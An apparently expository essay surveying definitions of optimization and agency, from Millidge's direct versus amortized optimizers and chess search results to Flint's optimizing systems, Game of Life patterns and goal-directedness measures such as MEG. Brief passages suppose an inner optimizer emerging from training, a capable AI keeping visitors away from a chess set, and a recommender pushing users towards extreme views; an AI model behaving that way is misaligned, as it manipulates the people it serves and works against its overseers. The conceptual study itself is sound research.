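A system that doesn't search when it acts may still depend on a search that someone ran earlier. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022), Beren Millidge divides optimizers by when the computation happens. A direct optimizer works out a good answer to each new problem as it arises. An amortized optimizer has learned a mapping from problems to answers, usually from many examples of solved problems, and applies that mapping to the new problem. "Amortized" refers to spreading a large initial computation over many later uses.

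For a delivery firm, direct optimization means comparing routes every morning. Amortized optimization means training a network on thousands of mornings with known good routes, and then using whatever route the network outputs. In symbols, close to those a commenter suggested to tidy up the post's own equations,

$$\text{direct:}\quad y(x) = \arg\min_{y} L(x, y)$$

$$\text{amortized:}\quad y(x) = f_{\phi^*}(x), \qquad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D}\left[\ell\big(f_\phi(x'), y'\big)\right]$$

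where x is the morning's list of deliveries, y is a route and L is its length. The network f has weights φ, D is the collection of solved examples, and ℓ measures how far the network's route is from the known good one. The amortized optimizer also depends on a minimization, but it is over weights and it finishes before the new morning begins.

With unlimited computing power, the direct optimizer would find the shortest route, while the amortized one would produce the best guess its examples support, which may not be the shortest route if the examples were poor. Millidge applies this to asking a language model trained on today's internet for a textbook from the year 2100. Even a perfect model of that data would produce what people today write when they imagine such a textbook, because more computing power would only improve the imitation.

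Suppose one model scores a language model's answers for quality. A developer can generate a hundred answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. Or the developer can use the scores to train the language model until a single answer is usually good, which is amortized optimization.

### Chess with and without search

Chess makes the difference measurable because the same network can play with or without search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates how the game will end. Without search, it chooses moves using only these probabilities.

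A program that uses search builds a tree of possible continuations. It follows lines that look promising or that it has barely explored, uses the network to evaluate each new position, and passes that value back to the moves that led there. Suppose the network at first prefers a move that wins a pawn, but the search then finds a dangerous reply. The move's estimated value falls, and the search uses more of its remaining steps to explore safer moves.

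Braun measured strength in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about 91%. Without search, the network rated 1,658. It rated 2,456 with 100 search steps per move, 2,925 with 1,000, and 3,251 with 100,000. The network's weights stayed the same, so the whole gain came from computation during the game. The ratings come from matches against one engine, Stockfish 13, and aren't comparable with human ratings.

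Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a learned mapping can play chess without search. They used Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that does search, to score about 15 billion moves from 10 million human games. That would have taken a single processor roughly 8,864 days, but this initial computation is amortized over the moves the network later plays. The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans, but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that programs may exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more than humans do.

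The network could also fail to finish a game it was winning. In an overwhelmingly winning position, many moves got the top score, including moves that started different winning plans. The network had no memory of its previous moves, so it could keep switching plans. Each choice was fine when judged separately, but a controller's choices also have to work together. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions, so the player that earned the 2,895 rating occasionally had help from search.

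Most strong systems combine the two methods. In AlphaZero-style training, the network learns to predict how much of the search went to each move. It learns to produce in one pass something close to what previously took a search, and the next search then starts from a better network. According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), this imitation has a flaw because the training games come from a player with search, and the weaker network playing alone gets into positions that those games rarely contain. The combination is still very strong. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues put a new network inside the search of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, and gained over 100 Elo points. Versions of the engine then beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments.

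*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes two ways to combine a language model with tree search. In one, a separate search program uses the model to suggest and evaluate moves. In the other, the model learns to write out a search tree as text and then choose a move, so the search is readable in the model's output even though no separate program runs it.

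### Are amortized systems safer?

Millidge thinks the two kinds of optimizer differ in safety. A direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways unlike anything it has done before, so its objective has to be right. An amortized system's behavior depends on how well its mapping generalizes, so it should mostly stay close to the training data, and developers can influence it through that data. He expects advanced AI to combine both kinds but be mostly amortized, as he thinks humans are.

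Commenters objected that an amortized system is only as harmless as its data. If an agent explores widely during training, the examples it learns from may include the same solutions developers feared a direct optimizer would find. The objection seems right, and it limits Millidge's claim to systems whose data someone has checked or has good reason to trust.

He also accepted that training an amortized system might produce a direct optimizer inside it, which is how he understood mesa-optimization. He thought this would be difficult within one pass through a network, because the pass has a fixed length and a search needs many repeated steps. One commenter replied that nobody knows what direct optimization requires, and that a fixed-length network might be able to do it.

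### A difference of degree

Chess players described as "searchless" don't all avoid search to the same extent. Some take the move with the highest probability. Others, including the main network of Ruoss and colleagues, score every legal move and choose the best, which is a selection among about 30 options. They also tested two older systems at three levels of search:

| Network | Most probable move | Best-scoring next position | Tree search, 400 simulations |
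|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

These Elo ratings come from a single tournament. Leela with no look-ahead was stronger than AlphaZero with one step of look-ahead, so the amount of search alone doesn't determine how well a system plays.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, which Demski wrote two years after his original post, describes a similar range of methods outside chess. A student asked to minimize (x − 3)² could try a million values of x, follow the slope downhill, or see from the algebra that the answer is 3. A student who had seen the question before could remember the answer. It's hard to say where along this range searching becomes knowing. Demski proposed not drawing a line, arguing that a searcher and a controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective at steering towards a bad result.

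Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out that this would include every highly competent policy. Demski then added a requirement that the system not be completely short-sighted. A program that answers each question as well as it can, without regard for what happens afterwards, may be very competent without steering the world anywhere. Demski wasn't sure how to define "short-sighted" precisely.

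Demski also said that his earlier definition of an agent might be too restrictive. He had defined an agent as both a searcher and a controller, meaning that it uses an internal search to accomplish something in the outside world. This definition includes a chess engine but not a thermostat. Another participant in the discussion liked the definition, but noted that someone can write a proof or a poem one line at a time, guided by intuition, and reach a very specific result without searching through proofs or poems. If a language model produced a plan this way and carried it out, it would steer events without searching, so the definition wouldn't count it as an agent.

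## Can an optimizer be recognized by where a system ends up?

We can define an optimizer by where it tends to end up, regardless of how it works. *The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move to a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set of starting states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The larger set is called its basin of attraction.

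Other definitions start by dividing the world into an optimizer and the thing it acts on. Flint treats both as one physical system, such as a robot and the vase it is moving, and asks what that system tends to do under the laws of physics. An observer therefore doesn't have to identify the agent first, a step Demski thought Yudkowsky's measure required. Flint's test also differs from Yudkowsky's measure, which gives a high score in bits when the final state was improbable. Flint asks whether the system would still have reached that state after a push in the wrong direction.

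Three of his examples show how the parts of the definition fit together.

| | Ball in a valley | Program computing √2 | People building a house |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Positions and speeds of the ball | Physical states of the computer, including its current estimate | Arrangements of people, materials and site |
| Basin | Anywhere in the valley | A working computer that runs the program, with any of a wide range of estimates | Any arrangement with able workers and usable materials |
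| Target | The ball at the bottom | √2 in memory, as precisely as the computer can store it | A house that matches the blueprint |
| It recovers from | A shove | A new value for the estimate | The loss of a few walls overnight |
| It doesn't recover from | A change of shape from ball to cube | Damage to the program's code | The loss of the workers |

The program uses gradient descent to minimize (x² − 2)². If it starts from a guess of 1 and each step is 0.05 times the slope, its next estimates are 1.2, 1.33, 1.39 and 1.41. Suppose somebody pauses the program and overwrites the estimate with 2. The next step brings it to 1.2, and then it climbs back towards 1.414. Flint points out that this is unusual. If somebody overwrites a variable in the middle of a payroll calculation, the program will probably crash or pay people the wrong amount.

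Flint describes the basin as including every number the computer can store, but some of those numbers don't lead to √2. A guess of −1 leads to −√2, where the function is equally low, and a guess of 0 never moves because the slope there is zero. With steps of this size, a guess of 4 jumps to −7.2, then to about 65, and never comes back. So this basin has a rim, as the valley does. Flint says that a system pushed past the rim of its basin dies, and he describes an existential catastrophe as life on Earth going past the rim of its basin.

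The builders work in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint, so nothing outside the system helps them. They can recover from far more kinds of interference than the ball can, but they have a limit too, since scrambling the chamber's atoms thoroughly enough would destroy both the builders and the bricks.

A commenter objected that some optimization involves no gradual approach. A student who solves (x − 3)² by algebra writes down 3 without making successively better guesses, and a program can do the same. One reply was that a running program always passes through a series of physical states, so there is still a starting point. That is true, but if somebody alters a line halfway through the algebra, the answer comes out wrong, so the solver lacks the ability to recover that Flint considers essential. He also excludes a network that labels faces in a single pass. A chess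 network without search would fail the test too while it computes one move. Over a whole game it might pass, because the network and the board together can reach a win against a weak opponent from many positions, even after unexpected moves.

### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree and compares systems in three respects.

A system's robustness is the range and size of the disturbances it can absorb. Suppose an engineer adds a robot to the valley and programs it to get the ball to the bottom. The new system is more robust because the robot can lift the ball over a wall that would have stopped it. But the robot also adds weak points, since one flipped bit in its memory might disable it, while hardly any microscopic change would stop a ball from rolling.

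Duality is how clearly the system divides into an engine and the thing the engine works on. A robot and a vase divide easily, but a tree doesn't. It grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling, and may sprout again after someone cuts through the trunk, but no part of it does the optimizing for the rest. Its DNA can't be singled out as the engine, because every cell has a copy and the copies do nothing without the cells' machinery and the water and sugar that the whole tree supplies. The search definition groups plants with the bottle cap, but under Flint's definition they are impressive optimizing systems. He thought in 2020 that no machine could match a tree's ability to gather resources in so many environments.

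Flint uses the same idea to answer Filan's example of the liver. A person trying to earn money and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system whose target is a high bank balance. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the part that optimizes to asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. Filan replied that he considers the liver an optimizer of its tasks in the body, but not of its owner's income. His distinction seems right, and Flint's definition can express it if we draw a smaller boundary around the system. A liver and the blood it cleans return to a healthy state from many unhealthy ones, but no similarly small system containing the liver reaches a high bank balance from many starting points.

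We can't always recognize the engine by its fragility. A commenter suggested this test because small changes tend to break a robot but not a vase. The commenter soon found a counterexample, and Flint agreed with it. An AI that runs on many servers and survives the loss of any one of them is not fragile, but it is still the engine.

A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a new target while leaving it just as good at getting there. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different shelf. But redirecting a rolling ball would require reshaping the valley, and giving a tree different leaves would require editing the DNA in all its cells. A thermostat is easy to retarget because it has a dial. Making its thermometer read two degrees low also works, because the thermostat will then keep the room two degrees warmer.

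### Does the bottle cap get back in?

Flint applies the definition to Filan's bottle cap by treating the bottle, cap and water as the system. The target is all the water being inside the bottle, and the only states that lead there are those in which the water is already inside. The basin is therefore no larger than the target. If someone moves one molecule outside, nothing brings it back. Like the bottle system, a rock on a beach doesn't meet the definition, because it stays in one piece but wouldn't reassemble if it broke.

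A scientist who read the essay thought this depended too much on how Flint drew the basin, and suggested starting with every position the water could have in a sealed room. If the cap let molecules in but not out, they would all eventually end up in the bottle and the system would qualify, though physics doesn't allow such a cap without a supply of energy. An ordinary cap still fails with this larger set of starting states, so the criticism improves Flint's test without changing his verdict. An observer should first choose a wide set of starting states and then see whether the system moves to the target.

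Another reader objected that water in an upturned cap will evaporate whether there is a drop of it or a capful, so the cap seems to have a target after all. Flint answered that he had meant a cap that closes a bottle, to which this objection doesn't apply. He granted that a container built to evaporate water from anywhere inside it and condense it in one spot would be an optimizing system, though a very simple one, much like a ball rolling downhill.

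One drawback of excluding systems that merely keep things as they are is that some of them could be highly capable. A commenter imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, and which stops trying once anyone disturbs the pieces. As with the cap, the basin is the same as the target, so Flint's definition excludes this AI, however much it might do to keep people out of the room. If we changed the target to "the pieces are in place and nobody is near them", a visitor would count as a disturbance that the AI corrects, and the system would qualify. But we would choose that target only if we already knew how the AI deals with visitors.

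### A world made of squares

To make the definition exact, *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (Krakovna and Kumar, 2021) applies it to a very simple world, Conway's Game of Life. This world is an endless grid of squares, each live or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes alive if exactly three are. All other squares are dead at the next step. The rules do not distinguish an agent from its surroundings, since both are patterns of squares.

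In Conway's Game of Life, a pattern called an eater qualifies as an optimizing system. Gliders are five-square patterns that travel diagonally across the grid. When one reaches an eater along the right path, the eater destroys it and then returns to its own shape. Many boards with different gliders approaching therefore end up as the same board, with only the eater on it. A glider doesn't qualify, because it never returns to its old path after a collision redirects it. Flint says a satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

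Krakovna and Kumar call a pattern p robust for a set of target boards P, within a set of surroundings C, if

$$\text{for every } c \in C \text{ there is an } n \text{ such that } \text{step}^n(c(p)) \in P$$

Here c(p) is the board that results from placing p in the surroundings c, and stepⁿ means applying the rules n times. The basin of attraction is the largest C for which this holds. The surroundings include any disturbances from the start, so a disturbance at step fifty could be a glider already on course to hit the pattern then, rather than an experimenter's interference.

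Krakovna and Kumar define retargetability in the same way. A glider gun, for example, keeps producing gliders, and rotating the gun by a quarter turn sends them to a different quarter of the board. Other patterns work as computers, and changing their input changes their target. But a stray glider that hits the input could also change the target, so they suspect it may be hard for a pattern to be both retargetable and robust.

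Their formula is easy to satisfy. If P contains every board with p on it, any pattern reaches the target at step zero, whatever its surroundings. This means little because P is so large, but Krakovna and Kumar left open how to measure the size of a set of boards. They considered the number of boards, the number of live squares, and the length of the shortest description.

They classed the block, a two-by-two group of live squares, as a non-optimizer, like the bottle cap. But a commenter noted that a block repairs itself after losing any one of its four squares. The other three survive because each has two live neighbours, and the empty corner comes back to life because it has three. At least five boards therefore lead to the intact block. An extra live square beside the block can destroy it, but Flint doesn't require a system to survive every kind of disturbance. By his standard, the block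 seems to be a weak optimizing system.

In the first version of their post, Krakovna and Kumar also counted the empty board, a counterpart to death, as an optimizing system because a few scattered live squares on it soon die out. They withdrew this example when they realized that it would make every finite pattern an optimizing system. A lone live square far from a block, for example, also dies and leaves the block as it was. One commenter accepted this result, arguing that if two planets in a distant star system are falling towards each other, the universe is an optimizing system for their collision whatever people on Earth are doing, and that we can study the two processes separately. This is reasonable, but it means that calling a whole board or universe an optimizing system is not very informative until somebody specifies which part they mean.

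### How small is a small target?

Flint requires the target to be small compared with the basin, but he doesn't set a threshold. A commenter asked whether a target with one state fewer than the whole space would count, and suggested using the ratio of the two sizes. If a system goes to one state from any of 1,024 equally weighted states, the ratio is 1,024 to 1, or 10 bits.

The ratio has the same flaw as the score for the machine that prints 0, because a program that keeps setting a variable to zero has a larger basin when the variable has more digits. An observer can also enlarge any system's basin by adding irrelevant variables to the description and assuming they always return to zero.

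Everything alive eventually dies, and by the second law of thermodynamics a closed system tends towards maximum entropy, with its matter and energy spread almost evenly. Systems seem to reach both outcomes from nearly any starting point, but neither outcome is a small target. A commenter on the Game of Life study remarked that there are a great many ways to be dead. Flint makes the same point about entropy. Nearly all possible arrangements of the universe's particles are already close to maximum disorder, so the target takes up almost the whole basin. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

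Another reader used this reasoning against Flint's own examples. Entropy also increases when a mushroom grows in a sealed box of soil, so the atoms can be arranged in more ways with a mushroom in the box than before it grew. It increases for the ball too, because by the time the ball comes to rest, its energy of motion has become heat, which the atoms of the ball and valley can share in an enormous number of ways. If we count arrangements of atoms, the target is not smaller than the basin in either case.

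We can avoid this by ignoring the atoms. If we divide the valley into 100 patches and record only which one the ball is in, the target is one patch out of 100. But a similar description makes rising entropy qualify too. An unevenly heated metal bar will end up at an even temperature, and if we record only temperatures, that even state is a tiny target with a large basin. Described this way, the universe is an extremely powerful optimizing system that takes almost forever to reach its target.

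So Flint takes atoms into account when he excludes the universe but not when he includes the ball. To apply one standard to both, he would need a rule for which details to ignore. Armstrong faced this same coarse-graining problem when he tried to pair up possible worlds. None of the replies gives such a rule, and I doubt one exists independently of what the observer cares about.

Flint does answer a related objection, which is that any sealed system will eventually run out of power and decay into a uniform gas, so strictly speaking the house is only a temporary state. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or adding a time limit, so that a system qualifies if it tends towards its target up to some time T. This seems fair, since we call a thermostat a temperature regulator even though it will one day fall apart.

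The choice of target matters as much as the choice of details. The scientist who questioned Flint's basin pointed out that atmospheric drag slowly brings satellites down, so a satellite that doesn't qualify with its original orbit as the target would qualify with "scorched junk on the ground" as the target. A satellite with rockets that correct its course also qualifies with its orbit as the target. Drag is a disturbance when the target is the orbit, but when the target is junk on the ground, drag moves the system to its target and the rockets are the disturbance.

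### Are simple attractors too boring to count?

In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system approaches from a wide range of starting points. Flint acknowledges that his idea is very close to this one. A later review of *The ground of optimization* argued that the two are the same, and that the phrase about disturbances is redundant. A disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin can't stop it from reaching the target, because every state in the basin leads there.

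If a system needs only an attractor to count as an optimizer, many uninteresting systems qualify. Flint accepted that a galaxy with a black hole pulling in the matter around it is an optimizing system, and so is a large planet that will absorb its smaller neighbours. He compared both to the ball and admitted that he didn't yet have a good definition of agency.

The reviewer thought this left out the most important thing about AI, which is learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing beforehand which one it is in. A theory of the risks from optimization that didn't require this ability would have to cover pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different remedies from AI. The reviewer also noted that Flint describes a class of AI systems that optimize without being agents, but his only example is a tree.

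Flint's definition doesn't require learning, as the objection says, but it can describe learning. His system includes the surroundings, so different worlds are different starting states. A robot that can navigate any of a thousand unfamiliar buildings has a much wider basin than one that follows a fixed route in one building. The difference between the robot and the ball would then be the variety of situations each can handle, which is a matter of degree.

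Dovetail counts simple attractors as optimizers, though it acknowledges in *Defining optimization* that most people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive, and that simple attractors are neither. This choice is sensible for a group that wants general theorems. But because even a metal bar can pass the test, it is less helpful to someone who wants a warning sign.

### Moving up an ordering

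Some goals have no target states. If someone wants to travel as fast as possible, there is always a faster speed to aim for. The commenter who gave this example suggested replacing the target with a utility function and asking whether a system tends to increase utility.

Flint was wary of using any ranking of states, because somebody can always invent a ranking that makes whatever happened an improvement. The commenter answered with the example of a rock in a box in an otherwise empty universe. If you move the rock out of the box, nothing happens in response, so it is hard to describe the rock as pursuing anything. Flint then became more open to a ranking, if it came with a measure of how tightly the system narrows down its possible states.

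Altair and Dovetail define optimization as movement up an ordering of states. *Order-theoretic optimization* also orders times from earlier to later, and it allows an optimizing system, such as a ball on a hill, to contain no optimizer.

The two orderings show whether a system is improving, but not whether it improves more than another system does. For that, Altair adds a default distribution and takes the difference between the scores of two states in Yudkowsky's bits:

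$$\Omega(y \mid x) = \log_2 \frac{p_x}{p_y}$$

where x is the earlier state, y is the later one, and $p_x$ and $p_y$ are the default probabilities of a state at least as good as each. With Armstrong's eight equally likely states, going from the fourth best to the best counts as log₂(½ ÷ ⅛), or 2 bits. Going back counts as −2, and staying put counts as zero.

By that measure, the AI guarding the chess set seems to do nothing, because the pieces never move. However, Altair lets the default distribution change over time. Suppose the pieces are in place in the morning and, without a guard, would still be in place by evening one time in four. The same position then scores 0 bits in the morning and 2 in the evening, so the guard gets credit for 2 bits. But the bottle cap again counts as an optimizer too, because it keeps in water that would probably have spilled. This definition therefore includes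 both the guard and the cap, which Flint's excludes. *Defining optimization* still lists the cap as a difficult case.

The same page lists the problem of invented rankings. Dovetail doesn't consider it a serious threat but says a good definition has to resolve it. One precaution in an experiment is to choose the ranking beforehand. Suppose a language-model agent has to repair a program that fails ten tests, and we rank states by the number of failures. The agent gets the number down to zero. If we then break three of its repairs and it fixes them again, we have evidence of an optimizing system without looking inside the network. A script that applies a prepared set of corrections once would also reach zero, but it wouldn't respond to the new faults.

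That experiment tests the network, the program and the surrounding software together. To call one part of this system the optimizer, we need to find the part responsible for the improvement. Removing parts one at a time won't identify it, because the repairs would stop if we removed either the network or the software that runs the tests. Filan's liver example has the same problem.

*Defining optimization* says that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system in the sense that agent theory researchers need, and that people mostly feel they know one when they see it. Altair says in *About this wiki* that he writes these pages himself and that their claims about optimization are opinions. Finding a definition is one of Dovetail's core research problems, partly because, according to its *Our research agenda*, the case that AI poses an existential risk still depends on conceptual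 arguments that give little precise guidance. A definition might be impossible to check on a real system, so the group is also looking for approximate methods that it hopes could estimate a system's target, strength and robustness.

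## Is a system an optimizer if treating it as one predicts it best?

We predict what other people will do mostly by guessing what they want. If a neighbour puts on a coat and picks up a dog lead, we expect him to walk the dog, though we know nothing about his neurons and can't say which way he will turn at the gate. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance, which means treating something as a rational agent whose beliefs and desires govern what it does. The physical stance instead means predicting what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics. Dennett held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

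Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, apply the two stances to three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that it "wants to reach the ground" does not. A thermostat is borderline, because "turn on the heating below the set temperature" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays well even without tree search. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a long list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short, so there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance, even though the network doesn't look ahead through moves.

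### When naming a goal shortens the description

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky gives two conditions for taking the intentional stance. The first is that it compresses your description of events: a message describing what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten your description of later events by more than the message's own length.

For example, a delivery robot passes 100 junctions with three exits each. A list of its turns takes about 158 bits. If the robot always takes the shortest route and you have a map, you can work out the turns from its destination alone, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million addresses. The destination also remains useful if a road closes, whereas the list of turns would be wrong from that point on.

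Now suppose 30 coin tosses produce a random-looking sequence. A mind may have wanted exactly that sequence, but specifying that goal takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses, so attributing a goal doesn't shorten the description.

The second condition is that there is no better description that leaves out optimization. Yudkowsky's example is a coin that always comes up heads. "The coin always wants to come up heads" predicts every toss, but so does "the coin always comes up heads", so there is no reason to mention wanting. He expects goals to give the better description when we can disturb a system enough to make its intermediate steps unpredictable, yet still predict a narrow final outcome. The delivery robot is like this when roads close unexpectedly.

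Usually the observer also has to work out the goal from the behaviour. In Yudkowsky's account, the observer uses some of the evidence to establish that there is an optimizer at all, some to identify its target and some to estimate its power. The hypothesis yields what he calls an "epistemic profit" only if it explains the remaining evidence well enough to make up for the evidence already used. If the robot's first ten trips suggest that it goes to addresses on a particular list, the eleventh trip can test that hypothesis because it wasn't used to form it.

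### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two broad hypotheses: the system is a device, which maps inputs to outputs by some rule, or it is an agent, which chooses actions to achieve some goal. If the two start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent})}{P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{agent}) + P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{device})}$$

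Each probability on the right is an average over many possible agents or devices, weighted by how plausible each was beforehand.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device in this world chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. That allows 24 situations, with four possible moves in each, so there are about 280 trillion devices. An agent heads for one of the four balloons by the shortest path, with occasional mistakes. The table shows their results converted to bits. A smaller number means the hypothesis predicts the path better, and each bit of difference doubles the odds in its favour.

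| Path | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29.0 | 65.7 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

The direct path favours "agent" by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon is so hard to reach that a simple device would be unlikely to get there. A system can therefore pursue a goal quite badly and still count as an agent.

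The results depend on which agents the observer considers. An observer might think the triangle that turns at walls wants to avoid them, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the calculation never tested it. In another run, the triangle set out for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing this path took 132.9 bits using agents with a single fixed goal and 93.0 using devices, so the triangle was classified as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the figure for agents fell to 43.7 bits and the triangle was classified as an agent.

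The Bayesian method also considers only two hypotheses, even when neither helps, as with the random path. Recording the path's 100 moves takes 200 bits, at two bits per move, without either hypothesis. Yudkowsky's first condition would reject the agent description here, but the Bayesian method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

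*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises two objections to this approach. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is too short to compress. Second, the method uses only what a system actually does, so an accident may look like a goal, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe.

"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider.

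Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It has a 75% chance of ending up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, while choosing left gives 30%. If an experimenter makes the ice so slippery that the mouse has only a 25% chance of ending up on its chosen side, these percentages swap, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has had time to learn about the ice will choose left.

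The experimenter can also identify the mouse's goal by arranging for the cheese to arrive regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to keep adjusting to the ice, which suggests that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

By this definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once the weights are fixed after training, the policy generally won't adapt to a change in what its actions do, although retraining would produce a different policy. They conclude that simple agents get much of their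 goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The definition can also reveal influence that developers meant to exclude. A recommender system rewarded for clicks might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, so that changing the real user's opinions earns no reward. But developers often build such models from records of past clicks. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the records would change, and so would the model and the system's policy. The system therefore still adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which Kenton and colleagues take as a sign of goal-directed influence.

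They prove that their procedure finds the right agents, but the proof assumes that every agent responds to each change with the best available policy and that experimenters can alter each part of the environment almost at will. Few real systems allow this. MacDermott and colleagues, whose work builds on this definition, also object that someone has to label certain variables, such as the slipperiness of the ice, as "mechanisms". If a diagram of the same mouse omits these labels, the procedure finds no agent.

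### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They start with a utility function and consider every level of success that a system could achieve on it. For each level, they find the policy that succeeds exactly that often and is otherwise as random as possible. Such a policy is a prediction that assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. The score is the advantage of the best of these predictions over random guessing:

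$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_D \left(\log_2 \pi'(D \mid o_D) - \log_2 \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual policy, and $\Pi_U$ is the set of maximally random policies for the utility function U. The sum is over the system's decisions D. In each one, the system observes $o_D$ and then chooses one of $n_D$ options.

Suppose cheese appears on the left or right with equal probability, and a mouse that can see it goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to the mouse's actual choice is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or −0.72. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields −1, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.28 bits. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make this 0.19. A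 mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident. They note that the score could be made negative when a system does worse than chance.

They also tested the score on a small grid where wind can blow an agent off course towards a cliff. They varied the size of the goal and used the best possible policy each time. The score, in natural-logarithm units, was 37.8 when the goal was a single square, 16.8 for three squares and 18.9 for four. The two larger goals scored lower because they are easier to reach, and doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of a goal.

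They then used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy. These scores stayed between about 32 and 35 for every goal size. With a large goal, the policy always went to the nearest squares, so it seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal than its actual one. A behavioural objective inferred this way can predict the policy well and still be wrong about which other outcomes would have been just as good.

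### Does everything maximize something?

Any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A man who falls down the stairs, for example, maximizes a function that rewards exactly that sequence of movements. If such functions are allowed without restriction, the claim that a system pursues a goal fits any behaviour and so explains nothing. The search definition avoids this problem by requiring an explicit objective, but the prediction approach needs another answer.

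Yudkowsky's test counts the bits needed to describe the goal. A goal that lists every bump takes as many bits as the description it replaces, so it saves nothing. Orseau and colleagues get a similar result by giving complicated goals a low prior probability or, in their experiment, by allowing only four goals. Both answers work, but they depend on what the observer considers simple, just as Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits depends on a default distribution.

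Kenton and colleagues rule out the invented goal without appealing to simplicity. The man would fall in the same way if there were a mattress or a tiger at the bottom of the stairs, so his fall doesn't depend on what it leads to.

MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for variables that exclude the system's own actions, such as where the mouse ends up. They acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the utility function can refer directly to its actions. For this reason, they think measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us little. Excluding actions only partly solves the problem, because if every action leaves a distinct trace in the world, a utility function can reward the traces. The observer also has to choose the right variables, because a system that is steering something nobody measured may get a misleadingly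 low score.

Yudkowsky's coin, which always comes up heads, shows a further gap. Suppose someone wins a bet whenever the coin comes up heads, and we score the coin for the goal of winning the bet. It scores a full bit on every toss. The score omits Yudkowsky's second condition because it compares the goal only with random guessing, not with the explanation "the coin always comes up heads". We can fix this by changing the winning side at random before each toss. The coin then wins only half the time and scores zero, whereas a mouse that follows the cheese from side to side keeps its high score. This is close to the test that Kenton and colleagues propose, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches in future work.

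### What if the observer knows too much?

Yudkowsky concedes that his conditions depend on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might predict a human by modelling the brain like the moving parts of a machine, without needing to consider what the human wants. If "optimizer" means "best predicted as pursuing a goal", the same person is an optimizer to a neighbour but not to this mind.

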